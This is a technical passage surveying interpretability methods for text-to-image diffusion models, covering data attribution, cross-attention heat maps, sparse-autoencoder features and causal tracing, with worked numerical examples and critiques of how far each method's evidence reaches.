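Here $D \setminus z$ is the dataset without $z$. Measuring this directly requires removing $z$ and retraining the model, ideally several times, because two training runs on the same data also differ by chance. Nobody can do this for every image in a training set of millions.

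Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, replace the retraining with calculus. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples balance out. Removing one example upsets the balance, and the model's settings $\theta$ shift by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_z$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves around the current settings.

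The approximation is easy to check on a model with one setting, which learns the average of its data. Trained on 1, 2 and 6 with half the squared error as its loss, the model settles at 3, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will shift the setting by (3 − 6)/3 = −1, to 2, but retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift would be only 0.1% too small.

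If $m$ is minus the loss on the picture, and $g_x$ is the gradient of that loss, then the influence is approximately

$$I(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, g_x^{T} H^{-1} g_z$$

An example has a large influence if learning from it moved the settings in a direction that also helps with the picture. The assumptions hold much less well for neural networks than for an average, because training usually stops before the gradients balance and retraining can lead to quite different settings. The matrix is also far too large to compute, since it has a row and a column for every setting.

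TRAK, a method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues published in 2023, makes the calculation manageable in two ways. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to a much shorter vector $\phi$, and it estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients themselves. Leaving out a weighting term, the score is

$$\tau(x, z) = \phi_x^{T}\left(\Phi^{T}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_z$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all training examples. TRAK averages this over several trained models to reduce chance variation. Georgiev and colleagues, whose experiment on restarting generation from intermediate states appeared earlier, adapted the method to individual denoising steps. In principle, this can connect a feature to the training images that mattered when the feature was settling.

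Mlodozeniec and colleagues, in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), kept closer to the original formula and developed a better approximation of the curvature matrix for diffusion models. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) aims to identify the training images that contributed to one concept in a picture, such as a character or a style, rather than to the whole picture. This would suit a user who wants to know which images contributed to the watercolour style of a fox picture, not which photographs of foxes did.

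### Checking attribution against retraining

The usual check on these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train a new model on each of many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and measure how well each model fits the picture. They also predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

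For instance, suppose a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the retrained models come out in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the score is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

The linear datamodeling score tests causal relevance, because researchers change the training data and measure the effect on the output. Zheng, Pang and colleagues used it in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) to compare two attribution methods. TRAK uses the gradient of the training loss, as the theory requires. Their new method, D-TRAK, instead uses the gradient of the squared size of the noise estimate, which ignores the true noise. D-TRAK beat TRAK by a wide margin, even though they call this choice theoretically unjustified, but its scores were still well below 1. It also did better when they removed the top-ranked images,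 retrained the model and measured how much the picture changed.

Comparing the two gradients suggests a possible reason. If $J$ describes how the noise estimate responds to the model's settings, they are

$$\nabla\|e - \hat{e}\|^2 = -2J^{T}(e - \hat{e}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla\|\hat{e}\|^2 = 2J^{T}\hat{e}$$

The loss gradient weights $J$ by the model's remaining error. When the model has learned an example well, this error is small and may be mostly random, so the gradient can lose information about what the model learned from it. D-TRAK weights $J$ by the whole estimate, which doesn't vanish as the model learns. This explanation of the result is plausible, but it doesn't derive the method.

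Someone who only wants to predict the effect of removing data can accept D-TRAK without a theory of why it works, just as people accept a well-tested drug whose mechanism is unknown. But the tests come from small models that researchers can retrain many times. They can't run the same test on a commercial generator, and without a theory they have little reason to expect the ranking of methods to carry over.

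### Reading a list of influential images

Suppose a user generates a picture of a lighthouse and receives a list of the ten training images with the highest scores. If the scores are accurate, the list is evidence that a model trained without a large group of the high-scoring images would fit this picture less well. That could help a company decide which photographs to license or an engineer find mislabelled data.

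The list doesn't show that the model combined those ten images. Each may have contributed a tiny amount, with most of the influence spread over millions of others. Visual resemblance doesn't confirm the list either, because a search for similar pictures would also return lighthouses without estimating influence.

Duplicates make the scores harder to interpret. If the training data contain 100 copies of one photograph, removing one changes almost nothing, because 99 remain. By the definition above, each copy has almost no influence, even if the model reproduces the photograph exactly. Since duplication is a major cause of memorization, one-at-a-time influence can be lowest when the source is most obvious. Removing all the copies together would reveal their influence, but someone has to identify them first.

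Attribution also can't explain why two runs of the same model differ. When one seed produces a dog and another omits it, both runs come from the same training data. A list of attributed images might show which ones the model learned to draw dogs from, and removing them might make omissions more common. But explaining why only one of the two pictures has a dog requires comparing the starting noise and everything the network computed from it, since only these differed between the runs.

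## Attention maps and the influence of each word

Unlike training data, attention weights might explain why two runs of the same model differ, because the network computes them afresh in every run. Plotting one word's weights as a heat map also makes them look easy to read. If the map for "hat" is bright over a monkey's head, a user will naturally conclude that the word caused the hat to appear there.

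### Adding up the maps for one word

A U-Net produces a separate map for every attention head at every denoising step, and the maps range from coarse to fine. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into one map per word. Their method, DAAM, has four steps:

1. Save the cross-attention weights from every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge each of the word's maps to the size of the finished picture.
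3. Add the enlarged maps together.
4. If a yes-or-no outline is needed, keep the positions whose total is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's highest value.

The total for word $k$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} \tilde{A}_k^{(t,l,h)}(x,y)$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is an enlarged map and $t$, $l$ and $h$ run over steps, layers and heads.

DAAM uses attention weights as a practical substitute for measuring each word's influence directly. Tang and colleagues first considered two direct methods. Computing gradients would have required a backward pass through all the denoising steps for every pixel. Changing the input and comparing the results failed in pilot experiments because even small changes gave very different pictures.

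To test the maps, they generated 200 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped. They outlined by hand every named object that appeared, then measured the overlap between outline and map (shared area divided by combined area). With $\tau$ at 0.4, DAAM scored 60.7 out of 100 on the ordinary captions and 58.3 on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20, and CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects, scored about 71. DAAM's scores are good given that the attention weights it uses were not trained to outline objects.

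Fifty people also rated how well each map reflected its word. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues describe this as evidence that the maps are plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from being faithful. The overlap scores also exclude objects that the model left out, because people can't outline an object that isn't in the image.

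### Selecting the relevant heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally, including heads that have little to do with the word. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used only the relevant heads in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*. They ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how often a concept such as "animals" drew more attention in each head than any of 33 other concepts. They then averaged the maps from the top 30 heads.

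On 100 pictures of single animals, using the 30 highest-ranked heads raised the best overlap score from 0.754 to 0.777. The 30 lowest-ranked heads scored 0.617 at the same threshold, so the ranking separates useful heads from less useful ones. The gain over DAAM is less certain, because Park and colleagues chose the number 30 on the same pictures, and at that threshold 20 heads scored 0.700 and 40 heads scored 0.741, both worse than using all 128.

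Head selection may be more useful for diagnosing ambiguous words. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. In the heads for animals, the map for "mouse" highlighted the rodent, and in the heads for electronics it highlighted the device. This suggests that writing "computer mouse" would fix the problem. But this is only one example, and Park and colleagues didn't switch off the animal heads to see whether the rodent would disappear.

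### Maps for joint attention

Diffusion transformers such as FLUX need a different method. In a U-Net, the word vectors stay fixed during a run, so a researcher can compare any word with the saved queries, even one that isn't in the prompt. FLUX uses joint attention, which changes the word vectors from layer to layer. A word outside the prompt has no such vectors, and adding it to the prompt would change the image.

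*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solved this by sending extra vectors through the network alongside the prompt. Each vector stands for a concept the user chooses, such as "dragon" or "sky". The concept vectors take in information from the image patches and from each other but don't affect the patches or the prompt, so the picture stays the same.

In each layer, attention produces an output vector $o_x$ for every patch $x$ and an output vector $o_c$ for every concept $c$. The map compares the two:

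$$m_{x,c} = \frac{\exp(o_x \cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(o_x \cdot o_{c'})}$$

Helbling and colleagues average this over the last 10 of the 18 layers that process text and image in separate streams. Ordinary attention maps use only the match between queries and keys, while the output vectors also include the values, the content that attention passes on.

They tested the maps on photographs that people had already outlined:

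| Method | Model | Overlap, one main object | Overlap, several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary attention maps | FLUX | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The last two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the method. DAAM's low score in the last column may be partly due to the older generator.

Helbling and colleagues added noise to each photograph and passed it through the network. The photographs were real, not generated from a prompt, so the word "dog" could not have caused the dog that its map outlined. A map can locate an object accurately just because the network recognises the object, so accuracy alone is not evidence that the word influenced the picture.

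ConceptAttention also fails the test of causal relevance by design, because changing a concept vector changes the map but can't change the picture. The patch vectors that concept vectors are compared with do affect the picture, but the method doesn't test what they contribute.

### Correcting faint maps

The brightness of a word's attention map depends partly on the object, so a faint map doesn't necessarily mean that the word had little influence. In *ELBO-T2IAlign*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a picture of a toy sloth and made the sloth smaller, covered part of it, or added copies of other objects. Each change made the map less accurate, as did replacing the sloth with an okapi, which is rare in training data.

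Their correction uses the model's own errors. They add noise to the picture, give the model one object's name as the prompt, and measure the error in its noise estimate. A small error means that the name fits the picture well. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the link between this error and the probability of the picture given the name.) They rescale the errors so that the best-fitting name has $n_i = 0$ and the worst has $n_i = 1$, and compute

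$$S_i = \gamma^{\,n_i}, \qquad A_i' = A_i^{\,S_i}$$

where $A_i$ is the word's map, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is 1/3. The best-fitting word keeps its map. The worst-fitting word's map gets a cube root, which lifts a value of 0.125 to 0.5. (The published algorithm has $1/S_i$ as the exponent, which would make faint maps fainter. The version here matches the paper's description of the effect.)

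The correction helped most in crowded scenes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the overlap rose from 22.7 to 26.2 on a dataset with 150 categories, but only from 67.6 to 68.2 on one with 20. The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer. DAAM scored 15.0 on the 150-category dataset, so most of the new method's lead over DAAM comes from other components, such as giving more weight to the coarser layers. Even the corrected maps match poorly in pictures with many kinds of objects.

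### What an attention weight can't show

A more basic problem, which calibration can't solve, is that softmax makes the cross-attention weights at each position add up to 1 even when no word fits.

Suppose the prompt is "a lemon and a cup", and consider one position on a bare stretch of table. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network choose among only three text vectors, with scores of 2 for "lemon", 1 for "cup" and 1 for the end marker. The weight for "lemon" is

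$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{12.83} \approx 0.58$$

and the other two get 0.21 each. Now suppose that nothing in the prompt suits this position, and every score is 10 lower. The weights are still 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. "Lemon" can therefore have the largest weight in a place where no lemon ever appears. In a real model, the end marker and padding can absorb much of the weight, so this doesn't have to happen, but nothing in the formula prevents it.

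DAAM's threshold adds to the problem because it is a fraction of each word's own highest value, so every word gets an outline, even if its weights are tiny everywhere. Joint attention relaxes the constraint somewhat, since a patch can put most of its weight on other patches, but its weights over words and patches together still add up to 1.

A large weight may also have little effect, because the network multiplies each weight by the word's value vector. If "lemon" has a value of 0.1 for some internal feature and "cup" has a value of 2, their contributions are 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.058 and 0.21 × 2 = 0.42. "Cup" therefore contributes about seven times as much as "lemon", despite its smaller weight.

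*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the same gap in language models. It examined instructions not to use a particular word. When the model failed to obey, its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006, the same as when it succeeded. The study calls attention weights "a *routing* signal", meaning that they show where information can flow from, not how the model uses it.

The attention map for "hat" may show where in an image the network used the word, but it doesn't show why the network generated a straw hat rather than a top hat, because both could produce the same bright patch.

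Comparing two words' maps can at least help flag pictures that may be missing an object. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", which often produced only one of the animals. Both objects appeared in 72–78% of pictures when the two words' maps overlapped little, but in only 10–36% when they overlapped heavily. Heavy overlap might cause the failure or might equally result from it. If the model has drawn only a zebra, both words may match the zebra better than they match the grass.

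### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already argued over whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify text, answer questions or compare sentences. They reasoned that if attention weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

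Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of each word's influence, and that changing the attention weights did not consistently change the model's prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative review, the original attention was strongest on "waste", but a different set of weights that favoured "was" hardly changed the prediction.

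Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too permissive. It chose new weights separately for each text and ignored the part of the model that normally computes them. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights:** replace the learned weights with equal ones to see whether attention matters at all. It barely did for sorting news, where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) went from 0.964 to 0.960. For detecting diabetes in medical records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
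- **Repeated training:** train the model from several random starting points to learn how much attention varies by chance.
- **Transfer:** give the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. For diabetes, the learned weights gave a score of 0.753 and equal weights 0.404.
- **A trained rival:** train a whole second model to make the same predictions with different attention.

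Such rivals existed, though their weights usually did badly in the transfer test. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that learned attention captures something real about which words matter, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful account. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after altering the weights in trained classifiers. They wrote that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a "fail-safe indicator".

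These were small text models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, studied models that read images and write out their reasoning. They blocked a model's access to parts of an image and measured how much less probable the model's words became. They then scored several methods on how well each predicted these effects. On one model, average attention scored 0.40, compared with 0.31 for random guesses and 0.71 for a gradient-based method.

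A combination of the same attention heads, with weights learned from measured effects, scored 0.72. The attention weights therefore contain a lot of causal information that plain averaging loses. DAAM also treats all heads alike. Park and colleagues select among heads, but they rank them by how strongly a concept activates them, without measuring any effect on the picture.

Some of the tests in this dispute have close counterparts in image generators. One is to leave inputs out, which Tang and colleagues had found impractical. Kim and No could do it because memorized prompts reliably produce the same picture. The padding mattered more than the words for those prompts, so heat maps for the words alone would have missed the main way the text influenced the copy.

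Editing methods are a counterpart to the test of alternative weights, because they change the attention and check whether the picture changes. The main evaluations of DAAM, head selection, ConceptAttention and ELBO-T2IAlign mostly compare maps with the outlines of objects instead. Training a rival model would be far more expensive for an image generator, because it would require a second generator that makes the same pictures with different attention.

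### Changing the attention to change the picture

The best-known editing method is Prompt-to-Prompt, which Hertz and colleagues published in 2022. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as modifying cross-attention maps to preserve the layout while changing the text. For example, a user generates an image of a snowboarder in a brown jacket, saves the maps, changes "brown" to "green" in the prompt, and generates again from the same starting noise using the saved maps. The jacket changes colour, but the snowboarder's pose and position stay the same. This is evidence that attention helps determine the layout.

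Tang and colleagues used the same technique to show that attention maps don't fully determine the image. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then kept all the attention maps fixed while changing "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden". The shovel changed, and the shed also became grey or wooden. Since the attention weights were identical, the difference must have come from the value vectors. The text encoder may also have passed traces of "metallic" into the vector for "shed". A heat map for "metallic" can't show influence that travels through another word's vector.

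Other interventions show that weights can affect more than layout. Self-Coherence Guidance corrected misplaced colours by strengthening the weights of colour words. This is consistent with routing, because the weights controlled where the word "blue" had its effect and its value vector supplied the colour.

Methods that change attention indirectly are harder to interpret. *BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) looked for social bias by comparing the map for a profession with the map for a gender or race that the prompt didn't mention. A word that isn't in the prompt can't have influenced the picture, so its map shows only which regions the network represents as similar to the word. The paper also steered generation to reduce the overlap between the two maps, and reports that this separated the concepts better. But the steering shifts the whole latent, as Attend-and-Excite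 does, so the picture may change for reasons unrelated to attention.

Even direct edits don't validate the heat map a user sees, because Prompt-to-Prompt inserts separate maps for each head, layer and step, whereas DAAM shows their sum. Very different sets of maps can have the same sum. Suppose two heads have values of 2 and 0 for a word. Their combined output is 1.8 if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but 1.0 if both weights are 0.5. DAAM would show a total weight of 1.0 in both cases.

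Reinserting the saved maps shows that they can preserve a layout, but it doesn't show whether the word, the starting noise or the exchange of information between image regions originally put the dog on the left. The queries come from the forming picture, so once a dog starts to take shape, its region will tend to match the word "dog" more strongly. The early weights may therefore help create the dog while the later ones mostly reflect it, and DAAM adds them all together.

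Baek and colleagues provide the most specific evidence about a single word. When they shifted the key vectors of the word for a missing object, that object often appeared. Because keys help determine the attention weights, this links a change in one word's attention inputs to one object. But the shift was spread over many heads and had a different direction in each, and a heat map of the word would not show this.

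## Internal features and causal interventions

Attention weights are a small part of what a generator computes. Each layer also produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the image. Lakhani and colleagues screened 1,489 records from 2020 to March 2025 and kept 81 studies, of which 35 analysed latent space, 16 dealt with data attribution and 14 with the dynamics of denoising. All but eight concerned image generation.

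In these studies, "latent space" can mean the noisy image, its compressed version, or the activations inside the network. The activations are the hardest to interpret because a single position in the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 1,280 of them, none of them labeled.

### Splitting activations into features

A single activation rarely corresponds to one concept that people can name. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has activations. The network can do this by giving each concept its own direction, or pattern across many activations, and using only a few directions at a time.

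A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features that people can try to name. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used this version:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each feature from the activations $x$, after subtracting a learned offset $b$. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ highest. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by their scores. Training mainly reduces the squared difference between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, without anyone specifying in advance which concepts the features should represent.

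A small example has two activations and three features, with the directions (1, 0) for "fur", (0, 1) for "tail" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog". The offset is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions. If the activations are (1.5, 1.6), the scores are 1.5, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.18. With $k = 1$, only "dog" stays active. The reconstruction is 2.18 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.31, 1.74), so one named feature approximates the two unnamed activations with a small error.

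Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders had 5,120 features for 1,280 activations, with 10 or 20 features active at each position.

### Naming features and testing the names

Training produces the features as numbered directions, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other models to outline and label the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline by more than 0.5. A feature could have several names. Other researchers show a vision-language model the pictures on which a feature is most active and ask it what they have in common.

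Either way, the name only records a correlation. To test whether a feature affects the picture, researchers add its direction to the activations while the model is generating:

$$x' = x + \beta f$$

Here $f$ is the feature's direction and $\beta$ sets the strength. This is called steering. To change a picture's style, Tinaz and colleagues added the direction at every position. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the directions of all features named after that object inside the quarter and subtracted them elsewhere.

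### Layout settles before style

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first tried to predict where each object in the prompt would appear by comparing its name with the names of the features active at each position.

At the first step, the predicted regions overlapped the finished objects by about 0.26, even though the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable. These predictions were rough. For comparison, marking the whole image scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, which used different pictures. The predictions improved until the middle step and then levelled off.

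Forecasts from the pass without a prompt were less accurate but also contained some layout information at the first step. If these forecasts reflect more than a general tendency, such as putting the main object in the centre, the information must come from the starting noise. This would fit Ban and Wang's finding that particular patches of noise attract objects.

The steering experiments tested ten objects in each of the four quarters, and three styles on 1,000 prompts:

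| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits counted as successful | Average rise in similarity to the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

An object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the early edits clearly worked and the late ones didn't. This order fits the theory of critical windows, in which broad features of an image settle before narrower ones.

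The fall from 80% to 35% is harder to interpret because the edit strength was 4,000 for early edits and only 400 for middle ones. Tinaz and colleagues found that early edits had to be strong, probably because information can bypass the edited layer through the U-Net's skip connections and the pass without a prompt. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, or might just have damaged the image.

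The success rates for style overstate how well the edits worked, because an edit counted as successful if it made the picture any more similar to words associated with the style. An irrelevant change might do that about half the time. The size of the increase in similarity is better evidence, and it was about three times as large for edits made in the middle of generation as for edits made at either end. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the style.

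In one picture with a large book and a teacup, an edit during the middle stage of generation was meant to move the book to the top left. The book stayed in place, and the teacup turned into another book. By that stage, features named "book" could apparently change what an object was but not where the main object stood.

### Features in other layers and generators

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram) compared layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using photographs of pets. The researchers gave GPT-4o the ten pictures that most activated each of 100 features and asked how specific their common theme was. GPT-4o judged 47% of the features in one decoder layer to be fine-grained, such as those responding to a single breed of dog, compared with 25% at the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net. Many bottleneck features responded to coarser properties, such as an animal's position in the frame.

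With photographs of more varied objects, such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck's features matched the categories better than the decoder's, so a layer's apparent role depends partly on the pictures used to study it. Kim and colleagues also passed photographs through the network with a blank prompt and little noise. Their results show what the network can recognise, but not which features it relies on to generate a dog from noise.

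*One-Step Is Enough* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one step. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that that study tested steering thoroughly and generated images guided by features alone. Tinaz and colleagues point out that a one-step model can't show how features develop over successive generation steps.

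Shabalin and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from a much larger transformer, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1. With ordinary training, more than 99% of the autoencoders' features almost never became active. The autoencoders still explained over 60% of the variation in the activations, because most of it lay along a few directions. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally cut the share of inactive features to below 30%.

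Automated naming worked better for these features than for the network's individual neurons. Steering with a feature often had the effect its name suggested, but only if the prompt already suited the feature. An anime-style feature changed pictures made from "A cartoon" but not those made from a prompt like "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details.

### Following a feature through the run

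Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each stage, so feature 1,722 at the first step may be unrelated to feature 1,722 at the middle step. They matched features across stages by comparing their names. Two later methods instead use one set of features for the whole run.

*TIDE* adjusts the activations according to the denoising step $t$ before the autoencoder processes them:

$$x' = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

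On new images, the adjusted autoencoder's reconstructions of PixArt's activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. A plain autoencoder trained on the same random samples of positions reached 0.962. The adjustment made a larger difference to the squared error, which fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The adjusted reconstructions are therefore somewhat more accurate, but these scores don't measure whether the features are easier to understand.

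Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to find when each feature enters the picture. Most activations at one step are predictable from the step before, so an ordinary autoencoder spends many of its features describing what the network has merely carried forward. Their method subtracts the predictable part:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + c_i)$$

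Here $a_i$ is the vector of activations at step $i$, and the matrix $W_i$ and offset $c_i$ give the best linear prediction from the previous step. Suppose a feature for stripes has strengths 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 over five steps, and the prediction is that each strength will match the previous step's. Subtracting the prediction leaves 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which marks the step where the stripes appeared.

To test this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they sampled each run at six points and switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four of those points. They then found the five features that had changed most compared with an unswitched run, and used when those features usually act to infer when the prompt had been switched. The inferred point was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% by chance. The same procedure with an autoencoder trained on the unsubtracted activations was correct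 in 25% of cases, no better than chance.

When a further check used the new prompt from the beginning, the method attributed the difference to the earliest possible point in 260 of 290 runs. On a diffusion transformer, with a simple classifier using five features, the method correctly identified when a switch occurred 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an autoencoder like the one in *TIDE* and 33% by chance.

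These results are good evidence about timing. A report based on them could identify the stage at which a change entered, which neither a heat map nor a risk score does. But five features weren't enough to identify the kind of edit, and Yeung and colleagues say that the features' meaning and causal role are still open questions.

### Finding a feature from a description

A user who wants a red dress can't search through thousands of numbered features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, built a search method for diffusion transformers:

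1. For each feature, collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture.
2. Turn the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text, and average them.
3. Turn the user's description into a vector with the same network and find the feature whose average is closest.
4. Add that feature's direction to the activations inside the outline of the object, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

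Searching for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses of any colour, so Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", which leaves mostly the redness. The subtraction improved the edits with all 15 of the autoencoders they used for steering, in each of three generators.

The test covered 1,000 edits and compared the method with a reference direction computed from a second picture that already had the requested change. At its best, a single feature achieved 86% of the reference's gain in similarity to the description. This is impressive for a feature found from text alone, but the figure uses the best strength for each edit, chosen by the same similarity score.

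A single feature can also change more than the user asked for. With one of the autoencoders that reached 86%, the change outside the object's outline was about 12% larger than with the reference direction. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture without bringing the dress any closer to the description.

### Causal tracing

Sparse autoencoders look for nameable directions. Causal tracing instead looks for the layers that carry a particular piece of information, by damaging the information and then repairing one layer at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models. For the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", it works like this:

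1. Generate the picture normally and save the activations of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" and generate the picture again. The style disappears.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but replace one layer's activations with the saved ones at every denoising step.
4. Measure how well the new picture matches the original prompt.

The effect of restoring layer $l$ is the difference it makes to the match between picture and prompt, which they measured with CLIP:

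$$\text{effect}_l = \left|\text{CLIP}(\text{restored}_l) - \text{CLIP}(\text{damaged})\right|$$

If the style returns, that layer's saved activations are enough to restore it. Human judgments of a small set of restored pictures determined how large a score had to be to count.

In Stable Diffusion, many parts of the U-Net could restore an attribute, but different attributes were restored by different parts. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions exchange information with each other, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, restored all four attributes.

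Basu and colleagues then edited that layer to change what the model drew. After an edit that took less than a second, pictures of the US president matched the name Joe Biden better (0.29, up from 0.22) and Donald Trump less well (0.23, down from 0.28). As a control, they made similar edits to the encoder's other self-attention layers, which had no such effect.

The single location may partly reflect where a repair can still spread, so it doesn't show that the encoder stores Van Gogh's style in that layer. A repair in the first layer can spread to later positions through 11 more blocks, whereas a repair in the last layer fixes only one of the 77 vectors that go to the U-Net. If the padding matters as much here as Kim and No found for memorized prompts, a late repair to one word might fail just because it leaves the padding unrepaired.

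The result also doesn't carry over to every model. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders, and found no single location in either encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net had a causal effect, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

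LocoGen, a more direct test that replaced tracing, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while three receive "a house in the style of painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those three layers control it.

Of the 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL, three starting at layer 45 controlled style and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. Both models are U-Nets, so these layer numbers can't be used to locate where a transformer such as FLUX processes the same information.

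### What the features leave out

A list of active features describes only the part of the activations that the autoencoder can reconstruct. In the layer that Tinaz and colleagues steered, this was between 50% and 63% of the variation. They added feature directions to the original activations, so that losing the unexplained part would not degrade the image. An explanation based on the features would still omit whatever that part contributed to the image.

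Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders. One explained 99.97% of the variation using 1.5% of its features, but only 0.5% of the features they sampled from it were active in enough different pictures to be searchable.

The same activations can also be split in more than one way. In the small example, "fur" and "tail" together reproduce (1.5, 1.6) exactly, while "dog" alone reproduces it almost exactly. The choice between them depends on how many features the autoencoder may use, not on any further fact about the network.

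Real models show the same problem. On FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a method that builds its features directly from sample activations. The two methods scored similarly on automated naming, but the autoencoders mostly found concrete things such as hats and faces, while the other method found colours, textures and regions. In Yeung and colleagues' experiment, 64% of features acted mainly at one point in the run when they subtracted the predictable part, compared with 4% when they didn't.

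Training the same autoencoder several times from different random starting weights would be a simple way to check how arbitrary the features are. Yeung and colleagues trained each version only once, so we can't tell from their results whether the same five features would reappear. The label "feature 1,722: cartoon" is therefore best read as one possible description.

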